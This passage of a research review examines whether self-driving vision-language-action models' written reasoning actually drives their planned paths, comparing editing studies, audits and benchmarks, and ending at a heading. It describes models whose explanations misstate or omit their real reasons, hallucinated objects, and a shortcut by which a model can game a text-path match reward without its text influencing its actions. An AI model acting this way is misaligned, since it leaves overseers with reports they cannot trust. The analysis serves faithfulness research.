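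The 10% limit may exaggerate this, however. The controller works in steps of a tenth of a second. If its target speed applies to the next step, a car travelling at 3 metres per second would have to brake firmly, at 3 metres per second squared, before its main action counted as slowing down. Gentler braking would count mainly as keeping speed. ORION uses a different controller, so it may pass the same limit more easily. Comparing the text with the planned change of speed over the next two or three seconds would be fairer to both, and would also count braking that the car is about to do.

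### High agreement with false and contradictory text

ORION had the steadiest agreement between stated intention and manoeuvre of the three models, but when Nguyen and colleagues edited its text, its driving did not follow the meaning of the text. Its text was also the least accurate. With a pedestrian in the lane, it contained invented objects or events in 50% to 72% of cases, depending on the distance, compared with 17% to 21% for the Alpamayo models. These figures exclude an invented car 30 metres ahead, which ORION describes so often that the researchers treated it as a known fault.

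Close to a red light, ORION's texts gave the wrong colour in 46% of the cases where they mentioned the light, yet text and speed agreed over 77% of the distance. At 10 to 20 metres from a pedestrian in the lane, its texts mentioned the pedestrian only 25% of the time, yet agreement was 82%. The agreement measure checks only whether the car follows the text's speed recommendation, so a text can score well even if it gives a false reason or omits the most important one.

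ORION also sometimes contradicts itself within a single output. Nguyen and colleagues read 126 sets of its three answers and found genuine contradictions in 18 of them (14.3%, 95% confidence interval 9.2% to 21.5%). In the braking text that they later reused in their editing experiment, the second answer places a stationary car directly ahead, but the third justifies keeping speed partly by the absence of other vehicles. An engineer can't tell from these answers what ORION's stated reason is, and so can't judge whether it is faithful.

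Fewer than 0.2% of the Alpamayo models' outputs contradicted themselves, though a single sentence leaves much less room for contradiction than three answers do. Contradictions tend to appear between outputs, such as switching between turning left and turning right from one step to the next. The texts also contain made-up details, mostly about vehicles that exist. When a car was stopped in the next lane 10 to 20 metres away, 40% of Alpamayo-R1's texts and 12% of Alpamayo-1.5's contained a made-up detail, typically that the stopped car was doing something such as overtaking.

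### An audit of 300 outputs

Mayumu, Deng and Mukala (2026), in *Is VLA Reasoning Faithful?*, report much worse figures for Alpamayo-R1 on recordings of real roads. They ran the model three times on each of 100 clips from PhysicalAI-AV, changing only the random seed, and conclude that its text matched the scene less than half the time. Software did all of the scoring by searching each text for keywords in ten categories of objects and ten of actions, then comparing these with automatically generated labels for nearby obstacles and with simple limits on the car's motion.

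The headline figure of 42.5% is the average of two scores, 35.3% for objects and 49.6% for actions, over the 282 outputs that had obstacle labels. The object score is the number of correctly mentioned objects divided by the number of objects that are either mentioned or relevant. If the car slows for the vehicle ahead, with another car in the next lane and a pedestrian on the pavement, the sentence "keep distance to the lead vehicle" would score one out of three, or 33%, although it gives the full and correct reason for slowing.

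Alpamayo-R1 normally writes only one sentence, so a low completeness score is largely to be expected. Its accuracy score was much better. When the text mentioned a vehicle ahead, the labels confirmed it 98.1% of the time, and Mayumu and colleagues counted only 25 hallucinations, or 8.9%. Some of those may be audit errors, since the obstacle labels cover automobiles, people, trailers and trams but not traffic cones or barriers.

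The count of 94 "missed pedestrians" needs the same caution. The audit treated pedestrians as relevant if they were within 30 metres in front of or behind the car and 15 metres to either side, which includes people walking away behind it. "Missed" means that the text didn't mention the person, though the model may well have detected them. Nguyen and colleagues found that Alpamayo-R1 mentions a stopped car in the next lane 99% of the time from a distance but only 57% of the time at 10 to 20 metres, when the car no longer matters, so an omission can be appropriate. There were also fewer than 94 people, because the audit counted each of the three runs of a clip separately. A count of the pedestrians in the car's path would be more useful.

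Mayumu and colleagues report a mean consistency of 48.3% between text and path, but do not give the formula. This mean is hard to reconcile with their results for individual actions, which are all higher: 100% for keeping the lane and for nudges, 69.0% for slowing down and 62.1% for stopping. They count 78 mismatches, or 26% of 300 outputs. The mean may be lower because texts without a recognised action also received a low score.

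The 62.1% figure for stopping is probably too low as well. A path passed only if the car's final speed was below 0.5 metres per second. A car that brakes from 12 metres per second at a comfortable 1.5 metres per second squared is still moving at 2.4 metres per second when the 6.4-second plan ends. The audit counts this as a mismatch, even though the car is stopping as its text states.

The model's action head outputs an acceleration for every step of the path. This doesn't fit the explanation Mayumu and colleagues suggest for why the model is better at steering than at speed, which is that the head has no explicit mechanism for committing to a speed. The perfect score for nudges is also doubtful. On the same dataset, Manalu and colleagues found that the same model's paths ended on the stated side only 49% of the time. The audit gives limits for stopping, slowing down and turning but none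 for nudging, so its nudge test may have been too lenient, and the endpoint test was probably too harsh.

Keyword rules have performed poorly where people have checked them. Yu and colleagues built a similar monitor with 200 phrases and fixed limits on motion. It found only nine of their 26 mismatches and wrongly flagged 13 matching pairs. A person could read all 300 of the audit's outputs in a day or two, and the result would be more useful than its present averages.

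One audit result that doesn't depend on these rules is that Alpamayo-R1 gave different explanations in 88 of the 100 clips when only the random seed changed. In the audit's one intervention, Mayumu and colleagues blurred the front camera's images and covered a tenth of them. The text and the path both changed in 83.4% of runs, which they classify as faithful. But text that varies this much with the random seed could easily change along with the path without being related to it, which makes the intervention hard to interpret. In another 14.3% of runs, only the path changed. They call these silent failures because someone monitoring the text would notice nothing.

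### Cars on real roads

All of these counts come from recordings or simulators. Companies have demonstrated cars that generate explanations of their driving, but no public case from a real road seems to include a driving VLA's text, its planned path, and a test of whether one affected the other.

The British company Wayve introduced LINGO-1 in September 2023. According to *UK AI company launches self-drive tech that explains actions* (Davies, 2023), it can answer questions about why it made a decision or took a particular action. A sensible answer could still be a rationalisation of the manoeuvre. LINGO-1's successor, LINGO-2, is closer to the models in the tests. Yu and colleagues group it with Alpamayo as a model that can output both text and a path, so a reasoning edit should be possible in principle. Only Wayve could run one, though, unless it released the model.

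CW-Net (Concept-Wrapper Network), a system from the self-driving company Motional and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has produced more informative cases. It displays short labels such as "Approaching Stopped Vehicle" instead of sentences. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026) describes tests of the system on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas, with a safety operator in the driver's seat.

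In one test, the car kept stopping near a traffic cone. The operator assumed that the cone was the reason, but the car still stopped after the researchers took the cone away. The display showed that the planner was responding to a stopped vehicle that wasn't there. Physically removing an object avoids the problems of editing images, but here it disproved only the operator's guess. The researchers couldn't remove the stopped vehicle, because it existed only inside the network. To test the car's explanation, they would have had to suppress the concept of a stopped vehicle in the network and see whether the car drove on.

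In the other case, the car detected a cyclist and stopped, but the display indicated that the planner wasn't taking the cyclist into account. Later analysis showed that a separate safety system had applied the brakes. A study that compared only explanations with manoeuvres would have counted "stopping for the cyclist" as a match, even though the planner hadn't stopped for the cyclist. Researchers testing real cars therefore need to record the planned path as well as what the car did.

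Tomov calls CW-Net's explanations "causally faithful" because the part that makes the final decision can act only on the displayed concepts. No driving VLA in these tests offers as strong a guarantee, since their action heads can also use the images directly. But the guarantee covers only the link from concept to action, so a concept can still be wrong about the road, as the imaginary stopped vehicle was. Concepts can also be missing. In the CW-Net preprint, *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (2024), Eoin Kenny and colleagues write that the network could not detect its bicycle concept, perhaps because it had seen too few cyclists in training.

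Kenny told MIT News that the live display lets people "test the system during deployment", and the cone is a good example. The public accounts describe a few such episodes but do not report how often the displayed concepts and the car's behaviour disagreed.

### What a mismatch proves

If a model writes "nudge left" but its path actually goes right relative to the lane, the sentence misdescribes what the car does. Engineers can establish this without further experiments, and it is reason enough not to rely on that sentence as a record of the car's planned manoeuvre.

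A model's text can affect its manoeuvre even when the two often disagree. Agreement was often low for Alpamayo-1.5, yet false sentences about stopping made it slow down. A mismatch also doesn't show which output was wrong, since some of Alpamayo-1.5's texts recommend unsafe manoeuvres.

Under Foutter and colleagues' strict standard, the scene can affect a model's path only through the text. They prove that a model meeting this standard never produces a genuine mismatch, so one such mismatch shows that a model fails it, although perfect agreement doesn't prove that a model meets it.

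Many matches would also occur even if the text and the manoeuvre were unrelated. If a car keeps its speed 90% of the time and its text independently recommends keeping speed 90% of the time, the two will match in 82% of cases when there are only two options (81% when both keep speed and 1% when neither does). Some of ORION's high agreement may arise this way. Researchers could measure how much by pairing each text with a path from another moment when the car was going equally fast, then counting only the agreement above the level those pairs produce.

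## Why studies of the same model disagree

Three groups have replaced Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning text with false text, and they describe the results differently. Nguyen and colleagues call the text "strongly causal". Manalu and colleagues found that the model responded moderately to the text's meaning, and they call the reasoning of the models they tested "weakly coupled" to the driving. Chembu and colleagues call the text "functionally decorative" because none of the text they inserted visibly changed the path.

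The first two groups found similar results in metres and disagree mainly about how to describe them. The third result conflicts with both. It comes from a small test in the appendix to CausalDriveBench (September 2026), a benchmark that mostly measures whether driving models can reason about causes.

### Questions about what causes what

Chembu and colleagues built the benchmark from 850 nuScenes scenes recorded in Boston and Singapore. For each sampled moment, the language model Claude Opus 4.6 generated a scene graph, which lists the visible objects and uses arrows to show which objects affect which others. For example, an arrow might run from a red light to the car in front, and another from that car to the self-driving car. The graph also sorts the objects into active causes, dormant causes and distractors.

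People reviewed every graph and corrected 46% of them. Nine in ten corrections changed an object's causal role, most often from cause to distractor, because Claude had treated an object as a cause when it was merely visible.

The researchers used the corrected graphs to generate 7,285 questions at four levels: which objects affect the car, which facts go together, what would happen if something changed, and what would have happened if something had been different. One question asks whether the green light, a tanker in the opposing lane, a car behind or an empty crosswalk is allowing the car to turn left. In an audit of 365 questions, an independent annotator disagreed with the official answer to three.

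Some questions test for overdetermination. For example, if a slow vehicle ahead would hold the car back anyway, the answer to "Would the car drive differently if the light were green?" should be "no".

The test covered ten driving VLAs and three general vision-language models. Five in six questions have yes-or-no answers, so random guessing would score 45.8%. The best model, the general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, scored 70.6%. Alpamayo-1.5 scored 36.9% and was one of four models below chance. Answers that the software couldn't parse counted as wrong, which may partly explain these low scores. But Alpamayo-1.5 scored only 16.7% on questions where it had to reject a conspicuous but irrelevant object as the cause of the car's behaviour.

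A model's score on one type of question can be misleading. On questions about two independent causes of the same behaviour, Alpamayo-1.5 scored 66.4% and Cosmos-Reason-2 scored 28.9%. Chembu and colleagues attribute this to some weak models frequently answering "no", which is often the correct answer to these questions.

Two language models also graded the explanations from 0 to 2. ORION got 57.3% of the questions right, but its explanations scored only 0.19. Every model was worst at explaining what its answer depended on, for example, that the car may proceed only while the light stays green.

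A high score on these questions would be useful, but it wouldn't show that a model's stated reasons are faithful, because the questions are about what caused the recorded car's behaviour, not the model's own.

### Good answers and accurate paths

Chembu and colleagues also compared each model's three-second path with the human driver's. Across the 13 models, the correlation between path error and question score was −0.1, so models that answered better had only slightly more accurate paths. UniDrive-VLA had the smallest path error, 0.68 metres, but ranked seventh on the questions.

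The conclusion that language and planning are "statistically decoupled" is based on only 13 models. With so few, a correlation of −0.1 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. The models also differ in much more than their causal reasoning. ORION, which learned to drive in the CARLA simulator, had an average error of 8.10 metres on real images, compared with the 0.68 metres that Fu and colleagues reported in simulation. That error may show how poorly ORION copes with unfamiliar input, regardless of how well it reasons about causes.

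Even a firmly established correlation of zero across different models wouldn't show whether any one of them plans from its text, which is the main question.

### A pedestrian who exists only in the question

The benchmark does test whether words can change a path, using 1,000 reference paths for scenes with an altered premise. In one example, the car is turning left at 4 metres per second towards an empty crosswalk. The model must suppose that someone steps off the far kerb, answer whether it would need to brake or steer, and then give its path for the next three seconds.

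Language models produced the reference paths, and software checked them for collisions, lane positions and physically possible motion. The researchers rejected 177 of 1,177 candidates. The remaining 1,000 are reasonable answers, but no human driver faced the altered scenes.

These tests describe a change to the scene in text but leave the images as they were, so the text may mention a pedestrian while the images show an empty crosswalk. If the model's planned path doesn't change, it may have misinterpreted the text, or it may be unable to plan for an imagined scene. It may also be relying on the images over the text, which is what a passenger would want on a real road. If the path does change, the model can follow a hypothetical instruction, but its own explanations could still have no influence on its ordinary driving.

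Most of the altered premises are even stranger. In 791 of the 1,000 cases, the model must give the path it would have taken in the past if something had been different. Driving VLAs learn to plan future paths, and Chembu and colleagues themselves describe this part as a stress test in an unfamiliar format.

When the premises were altered, ORION's path stayed essentially the same in 98.7% of cases and Alpamayo-1.5's in 34%. Alpamayo-1.5's path moved meaningfully in the right direction in 16.8% of cases. WiseAD's path did so most often, in 48.7% of cases, though WiseAD had scored below chance on the questions.

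Alpamayo-1.5's path changed in the other 66% of cases, but some of those changes may come from the new question format or from random sampling rather than from the words themselves. Adding an irrelevant premise, such as a different colour for a parked car, would show how many.

Chembu and colleagues also sort the models by how their errors changed. They call Alpamayo-1.5 "wild-swerving", partly because its error roughly doubled, from 1.31 metres against the human path to 2.70 metres against the forward-looking altered paths. But this increase doesn't show that the model's path swerved, because the error can rise even when the path stays the same. Suppose a model predicts the human path to within a metre, then repeats that prediction when told about a pedestrian. If the altered path stops an average of 4 metres short of the human path, the model's error rises to at least 3 metres. RecogDrive's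 error more than tripled in this way, with 89% of its paths unchanged.

The prompt may also bypass the action head, the part of Alpamayo-1.5 that normally plans the path, because it asks the model to write six positions as text in a fixed data format. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) describes the older Alpamayo 1's native prompt as asking for the reasoning and then the trajectory, which the action head generates. Alpamayo-1.5 can answer users' questions, according to NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1.5* (2026), so the questions are reasonable. But if the scored positions were the ones it wrote as text, they provide little evidence about the action head that would drive the car.

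### Five contradictory reasons at one junction

The masking probe is more direct because it changes the model's reasoning instead of the question. Chembu and colleagues used one scene, in which the car accelerates straight through a green light at an open junction. They replaced the model's reasoning with each of five alternatives: a pedestrian is approaching the crosswalk, the light has turned red and the car must brake, the car should accelerate through, it should turn left, or it should turn right. They repeated this with the images and the vehicle history each included or left out.

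If the text controlled the path, the five versions should have spread apart. The table shows how much they did in the two driving VLAs tested:

| Images | Vehicle history | Alpamayo-1.5 | OpenREAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | No effect | No effect |
| On | Off | No effect | No effect |
| Off | On | No effect | Some effect |
| Off | Off | No effect | Good effect |

OpenREAD seems to use its text only when it has little other input. Testing it with the images included would have missed the text's influence, as in the earlier examples of overdetermination.

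Alpamayo-1.5's paths showed "no measurable spread in any configuration". Chembu and colleagues conclude that its action head reads the images and the history "but never the rationale". They also tested the two general-purpose models, but these produced degenerate paths when the images were hidden, so the results are weak evidence about the models' reasoning.

The last row is the most surprising because "turn left" and "brake" gave the same path even though, with the images and history hidden, the inserted text was almost the only information left about the scene. Either the action head ignores the text, or the new text never reached it. For example, the software might have replaced the words while the action head still used the stored internal state of the original sentence. The five paths would then be the same no matter how much the model normally relied on its text.

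Testers can rule this out with a positive control, meaning an edit already known to move the path when the procedure works. Chembu and colleagues report neither a positive control nor a re-injection control for Alpamayo-1.5. OpenREAD's response shows that these rationales can move a path, but OpenREAD is a different model, and an error could affect one model's software and not the other's.

A re-injection control alone wouldn't have been enough. If the software silently kept the original sentence, feeding that sentence back in would also change nothing, and the procedure would pass.

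The distances between the five paths would also help show whether the injection worked. Different words nearly always change a network's output slightly, so if the action head started from the same noise each time and the five paths matched to the last digit, the injection almost certainly failed. If the paths were a few centimetres apart, the text probably reached the action head but had little influence. The published summary gives only verbal ratings such as "no effect".

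The public code doesn't resolve the disagreement. Chembu and colleagues have released their evaluation framework, but its June 2026 README lists no script for the masking probe. The folder for the reference implementation is also named "alpamayo_1_0", although the paper reports results for Alpamayo-1.5. The older model barely responded to stop sentences in the simulator, so if they ran it by mistake, that would explain much of the disagreement. The folder name is weak evidence that they did, but the version is easy to check.

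The probe's results do agree with those of the tests on recorded scenes when the text is removed altogether. In the probe, removing the text hardly changed Alpamayo-1.5's path when the model still had the images and history. Manalu and colleagues found that deleting the text moved the path barely more than rewording it did.

### The three tests side by side

| | Manalu and colleagues | Nguyen and colleagues | Chembu and colleagues, masking probe |
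|---|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 349 recorded driving events | Two empty routes and three obstacle scenes | One junction with a green light |
| Images | Real, in the model's native format | Simulated, unfamiliar | Real, from nuScenes |
| Inserted text | Edited versions of the model's own sentence | Three sentences in the model's usual style | Five contradictory rationales |
| How it entered | Fed back through the model before it planned | Processed token by token to rebuild the stored state | Put in place of the model's reasoning, with other inputs on or off |
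| Controls for the edit | Re-injection and paraphrase | Re-injection, with identical paths | None reported |
| Manoeuvres tested | Speed and steering | Speed | Speed and steering |
| Measure | Distance between paths over 6.4 seconds | Forward distance after 2 seconds, distance driven, collisions | Visible spread of plotted paths |
| Finding | Decision edits moved the path 0.48 to 0.64 metres on average | Stop sentences shortened the path by about 0.35 metres | No visible effect |

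The later papers don't reconcile these results. Chembu and colleagues don't cite the June simulator study, and Manalu and colleagues, writing in October, don't cite either of the other two papers.

### "Strongly causal" and "weakly coupled" in metres

The figures from Manalu and colleagues and from Nguyen and colleagues look different partly because they cover different lengths of time. If a sentence changes the car's acceleration by a constant amount, the gap between the old and new paths grows with the square of time. The stop sentences shortened the path by 0.33 to 0.39 metres after two seconds on the two empty routes. If the gap kept growing this way, it would be 3.4 to 4.0 metres after 6.4 seconds. In the recorded scenes, the edits that changed the decision moved the end of the 6.4-second path by 1.6 to 2.1 metres more than a paraphrase did.

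This conversion is rough, but it fits the recorded results fairly well. If the gap grew with the square of time, its average would be about a third of its final value, and the measured averages are about 0.3 of the final gaps.

The simulator effect is therefore about twice as large. That is a modest difference for such different experiments, especially since Manalu and colleagues subtracted the effect of paraphrasing and included steering changes. Nguyen and colleagues also expected unfamiliar images to inflate their figures. On the suburban route, Alpamayo-1.5 hallucinated speed bumps and animals and got stuck in all four trials. It finished the route every time when the sentence about accelerating on a clear road was inserted. This is good evidence that text can change how the car drives, but it comes from a model that was interpreting the images poorly.

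The adjectives differ because the groups compare the shift with different things. Manalu and colleagues divide it by the effect of blanking the cameras and get a fifth at most, so they call the coupling weak. Nguyen and colleagues look at whether the shift is consistent and in the right direction, and they report Cohen's *d* of about −1 for the stop sentences. Cohen's *d* divides an average difference by how much the results vary, so a tiny shift can have a large *d* if it is consistent. In Alpamayo-R1, a shift of 6.6 centimetres had a *d* of −1.08. (Nguyen and colleagues calculated that value from averages for each run, so it isn't strictly comparable with the values for Alpamayo-1.5.)

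A reader could accept both sets of measurements. The text is causal because changing it changes the path, and content-sensitive because the meaning of the new text matters. It is also weakly coupled to the path, because changing the text changes the path much less than blanking the cameras does.

Foutter and colleagues use "coupling" in another sense, to mean whether a model's paths improve when its reasoning does. In 200 samples, an annotator compared an Alpamayo model's sentences from before and after reinforcement learning, and the researchers checked which version's path was closer to the human driver's. They found a "weak and inconclusive coupling" because the paths often improved when the sentences didn't. But a model that always followed its sentence could also produce this result. If both versions wrote "slow down for the pedestrian" and the trained one braked more smoothly, its path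 would improve while its sentence stayed the same.

The three editing studies don't disagree under the strict standard of faithfulness that Foutter and colleagues set, because none of them found that Alpamayo-1.5's text fully controls its path.

### What could explain the missing effect

The claim that Alpamayo-1.5's action head never uses the text contradicts the results of two other groups, which measured an effect. The simplest explanation is that the effect was there but too small to see on a plot. If the car crosses the junction at 8 metres per second or more, it covers at least 24 metres in three seconds, and an effect as large as the one in the simulator would shorten that path by less than a metre. On a straight road, the shorter path would lie on top of the longer one and only the endpoints would differ, which is much harder to see on a plot than a turn.

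This fits the result with the images on. The model clearly didn't follow the instruction to brake for a red light, since an emergency stop would have shortened the path by many metres, but it could still have slowed as much as it did in the simulator.

The choice of scene may also matter, since an average over 349 events can include many where the text has no effect. For example, text would probably have little influence when a car is already accelerating through a plainly visible green light, because the vehicle history and the images both support continuing.

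Image familiarity is a less convincing explanation for the disagreement. Manalu and colleagues found that the text also influenced Alpamayo-1.5 on real images in the model's native format. If the text mattered only because the model interprets CARLA's images poorly, that influence should have disappeared on real images.

None of these explanations fits the tests with hidden images well. If poor vision gives the text more influence, removing vision should give it even more, and a plot would show a strong effect. Hiding every other input might push the model so far outside its training that it plans the same meaningless path whatever the text recommends. A failed injection would explain the result equally well, and also why the five paths coincided when the images were visible.

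### A test that could settle it

The most useful experiment would be to repeat the masking probe at the same junction, using Nguyen and colleagues' injection procedure. The weights are public, and the procedure can change Alpamayo-1.5's path. A tester would insert the five rationales and the simulator study's sentence about stopping for a car, fix the action head's starting noise, and switch the images and history on and off as before. The tester should report changes to the path in metres, separating changes along the road from changes across it.

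If the stop sentence shortened the path by several tenths of a metre after two seconds with all inputs on, the probe's "no effect" result would be wrong for this scene. The tests with the images and history hidden would then help explain the error. If different rationales produced widely different paths in those tests, the original injection probably failed. If the rationales still had no effect, the original probe may have worked properly but produced a change in speed too small to notice on the plot.

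If the paths stayed within a few centimetres of each other even with all inputs on, Chembu and colleagues would be right about this junction. Their conclusion about the model would still be too broad, because the same procedure changed the model's path on an empty street. The next step would be to run the test on many recorded scenes to find out where the text affects the path.

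## What happens to the test results when models are trained to match words and actions

Editing the reasoning text moves Alpamayo-1.5's path further than Alpamayo-R1's, although the two models have nearly the same design. Nguyen and colleagues attribute the difference to reinforcement learning, and NVIDIA has described a version of it that rewards a model when its path matches its text. Such a reward should make the text and path agree more often, but it might not make the text influence the path more.

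### A reward for matching the text

In *Alpamayo-R1*, NVIDIA calculates the reward with software that converts the planned path into a sequence of simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate", "stop" or "steer left". The software then works out from the text what the car is supposed to do, and compares the two using fixed rules. The reward is 1 if the text and path match in both speed and steering, and 0 otherwise. For example, the reward is 0 if the text is "slow down and nudge left" but the path slows down and steers right. It is also 0 if the software can't assign the text to one of NVIDIA's listed driving decisions.

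NVIDIA combined this reward with two others. A large reasoning model grades the text from 0 to 5 against a reference explanation, and a path reward penalises collisions, jerky driving and distance from the human driver's path. Training favours answers whose total reward is above the average for the same scene, and penalises drifting too far from the original model.

NVIDIA tried several combinations on a half-billion-parameter model:

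| Training | Path error (ADE, m) | Text grade | Match between text and path | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 2.12 | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
| Plus text reward | 2.19 | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| Plus text and match rewards | 1.92 | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| Plus text, match and safety rewards | 1.94 | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

NVIDIA reports a 37% improvement in consistency, from 0.62 to 0.85. If NVIDIA calculated this score with the same rules as the reward, it evaluated the model on the same measure it had trained the model to improve.

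In the other columns, rewarding only the text improved the text greatly but slightly increased the path error and worsened the match. If the path closely followed the text, it should have improved too. Adding the match reward left the text grade at 4.5 and cut the path error by 0.27 metres, so this training must have changed the paths as well as the words.

In NVIDIA's stop sign example, the model's text before reinforcement learning describes stopping and then accelerating, but its path stops halfway and never resumes. After reinforcement learning, the path completes the whole sequence. The closer match helps anyone reading the text, whether or not the text caused the path.

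### Changing the text to fit the path

A model can also earn the match reward by learning to predict its own path. Suppose a model passes a parked van on the left 90% of the time, whatever it writes, and its text names left and right equally often. The text and path then match half the time. If training teaches the model to always write "nudge left", the match rises to 90%, but a tester who changed "left" to "right" in the text would still see no effect on the path.

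The model can take the shortcut even though it writes its text before its path. It has the same images and vehicle history for both, so it can often predict which path it will produce.

The other rewards don't close this loophole. The text reward favours the reference explanation, and the path reward favours the human driver's path. Since the reference explains that driver's manoeuvre, a model that imitates both the explanation and the path well will match its words to its actions even if neither affects the other. Foutter and colleagues make the more general point that a model can write fully consistent reasoning while computing its action without using the text.

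NVIDIA writes that the discrete path tokens in the Alpamayo models' backbone allow reinforcement learning to refine the text and its match with the path together. But those tokens aren't used on the road. If the reward applied only to them, the car's actual path wouldn't match the text any better unless the action head picked up the change from the backbone's internal state.

### Which released models had this training

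The 10-billion-parameter Alpamayo-R1 model that outside researchers tested "has not undergone RL post-training", according to *Alpamayo 1*, NVIDIA's README for the released code. This can confuse readers of the original paper, which reports the benefits of reinforcement learning (RL) under the same model name. A user called dedarrow ran the released model in NVIDIA's simulator and found that it would write "nudge left to pass parked car" while its path curved right, causing collisions. The user asked NVIDIA whether the lack of RL post-training was the cause.

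Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with reinforcement learning, but NVIDIA's model card doesn't list the rewards. NVIDIA announced the model in *Expanding the Alpamayo Open Platform for Developing Reasoning AVs* (2026), where it credits the training with improving reasoning, path accuracy and "alignment" but doesn't give figures for each. Nguyen and colleagues say the training was meant to improve the match between text and action. The reward in the R1 paper is therefore a good guess at what Alpamayo-1.5 was trained on, but NVIDIA may have changed it.

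The model card for Alpamayo-1.5 repeats the 37% figure, followed by a leftover note, "TODO: update the number when have 10B model." The figure comes from the experiment with a half-billion-parameter model, so it doesn't measure how well Alpamayo-1.5's words match its actions.

NVIDIA also used reinforcement learning on the larger Alpamayo 2 Super, according to *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training*. None of the text-editing studies described here includes that model.

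### The same edits on both models

Two groups edited the text of both R1 and 1.5, and both found a larger response in 1.5. The table shows the ratio of 1.5's average path shift to R1's, using the urban route for 1.5's simulator results.

| Edit | Study | Shift in 1.5 relative to R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Swap in another scene's decision | Manalu and colleagues | 6.8 times |
| Rewrite with a different decision | Manalu and colleagues | 1.3 times |
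| Deny the decision | Manalu and colleagues | 5.9 times |
| Stop for a pedestrian | Nguyen and colleagues | 8.0 times |
| Stop for a car | Nguyen and colleagues | 5.9 times |
| Accelerate | Nguyen and colleagues | 1.6 times |

Nguyen and colleagues describe R1's effects as three to five times weaker. That range understates the difference for the stop sentences and overstates it for the accelerate sentence.

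The two studies used different scenes and different replacement sentences, so their agreement is good evidence that 1.5 responds more to what its text recommends. The shortcut would not explain this increase, because a model that had only learned to predict its own path would respond to false text no more than before.

But 1.5 doesn't depend on having text more than R1 does, since deleting the sentence had a larger net effect on R1's path.

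Agreement, which the reward is meant to raise, improved much less clearly. The side that 1.5 names still predicts the side of its path no better than chance. In the simulator, when the car was more than 20 metres from the pedestrian, other car, light or sign, agreement on speed was equal or slightly higher for 1.5 than for R1 in all seven types of scene. At closer range, 1.5 did better than R1 in five of the 13 comparisons, worse in seven and the same in one.

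Part of the reason may be that these tests define agreement differently from the reward. The left-right test checks which side the path ends on, which a bend in the road can determine. NVIDIA's software instead breaks a manoeuvre into short movements, so a left lane change may consist of steering left, briefly steering right to straighten up, and then going straight. If the rules accept any path that contains "steer left" after the text recommends going left, they will also accept some paths that end on the right. Scoring both models with NVIDIA's own rules and with lane-relative positions would show whether the reward failed or the tests measured something else.

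The comparison can't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, partly because 1.5 has a newer backbone. R1's model card, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 1* (2025), lists 700,000 reasoning examples, while the card for 1.5 lists 3 million. NVIDIA also gave 1.5 support for navigation instructions and training data from public driving datasets, many of which contain questions and answers. A model that has learned to follow "turn left in 200m" may also follow "nudge left" in its own reasoning more closely. The choice of rewards could matter too. Chembu and colleagues suspect it explains why some models lose far more accuracy on causal questions than others after driving training.

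NVIDIA released reinforcement learning scripts for R1 in April 2026, which make a cleaner experiment possible. A researcher could train two copies of R1 on the same scenes, one with the match reward and one without, then make the same text edits to both. The match reward would be the cause if only the copy trained with it followed the edited decisions, but something else in the training would be the cause if both copies followed them equally.

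### Checking every step of the reasoning

Foutter and colleagues think rewarding a match between the text and the path is too weak. They distinguish faithful reasoning from functional reasoning, which improves driving whether or not it reflects how the model chose its action.

In their comparison of Alpamayo's texts and paths from before and after reinforcement learning, steering improved most reliably where the newer text was better. But it also improved where the older text was better and where neither text fitted the scene. With only 200 scenes in total, each of these groups is small. If the two versions were the public R1 and 1.5, they also differ in the other ways described above.

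As a remedy, they trained a critic called Pinocchio to check the whole chain of reasoning. Their driving model describes the scene, justifies a move, chooses a speed and a steering decision, and then plans the path. Pinocchio makes five comparisons:

- the scene description with the images
- the justification with the description
- the decision with the justification
- the path with the decision
- the path with the justification

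For example, a fallen tree blocks the lane, and the model justifies changing lanes by saying that the next lane is clear and the centre line is dashed. If the line is solid, the justification is consistent with the model's description of the scene, but that description contradicts the images. NVIDIA's match reward would not detect this error as long as the car changed lanes. A chain counts as consistent only if it passes all five comparisons, so a model that passed each one 95% of the time, independently, would pass all five 77% of the time.

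The critic estimates the probability that each pair is consistent, and reinforcement learning uses these estimates as a reward. Foutter and colleagues report that this method improved faithfulness by 4% over training that rewards agreement between reasoning and action, and by 18% over training that rewards only accurate paths, while driving performance stayed competitive. They also used image-editing tools to create rare situations, and their model responded to these 1.6 times as much as a leading existing model did.

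"Faithfulness" is too strong a word here, because the critic checks only consistency, which doesn't guarantee faithfulness in Foutter and colleagues' strict sense. The edited scenes provide better evidence, although a model whose text and path respond separately to the images could also do well on them. The researchers consider training directly on text interventions generally impractical. Using such interventions to test a finished model is much easier, and would show whether Pinocchio gives the text more influence over the path.

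### Reasoning that makes a model cautious

Reasoning that a model is trained to write can affect its decision without making the decision depend on the right factors. When Oh and Lee cut the counterfactual reasoning out of reference answers, the models trained to write such reasoning assigned lower probability to the shortened answers, whether the right choice was to stop, slow down or keep speed. This is only weak evidence that the reasoning contributes to the decision.

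With reasoning, Qwen2.5-VL-3B recognised 75.6% of accidents, up from 60.9%, but the share of accident-free videos it judged correctly fell from 49.4% to 32.6%. The average of the two rates went from 55.2% to 54.1%, so the model was more likely to report an accident but no better at telling whether one had occurred.

Reinforcement learning didn't remove this bias. After one version of it, the model that wrote out its reasoning chose correctly in 41.9% of the cases that called for stopping, compared with 17.9% for the model that didn't. In cases that called for keeping speed, the model that wrote out its reasoning was correct 42.4% of the time, compared with 65.8% for the other model. Oh and Lee take the bias's persistence as a sign that the reasoning had changed the model's decisions at a deeper level. However, their training method penalises large departures from the starting model, so some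 of the original bias would probably survive anyway.

They also masked objects in the accident videos. People changed their decisions only when the masked object had helped to cause the accident, but the models changed theirs about equally often whether or not it had. This test includes a comparison with irrelevant objects, which Manalu and colleagues' removal test lacks, although it measures a choice between three actions instead of a path. A model can therefore learn to reason about causes and become more cautious as a result, without its decisions depending on the objects that help to cause accidents.

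### A planner that obeys its text also obeys its mistakes

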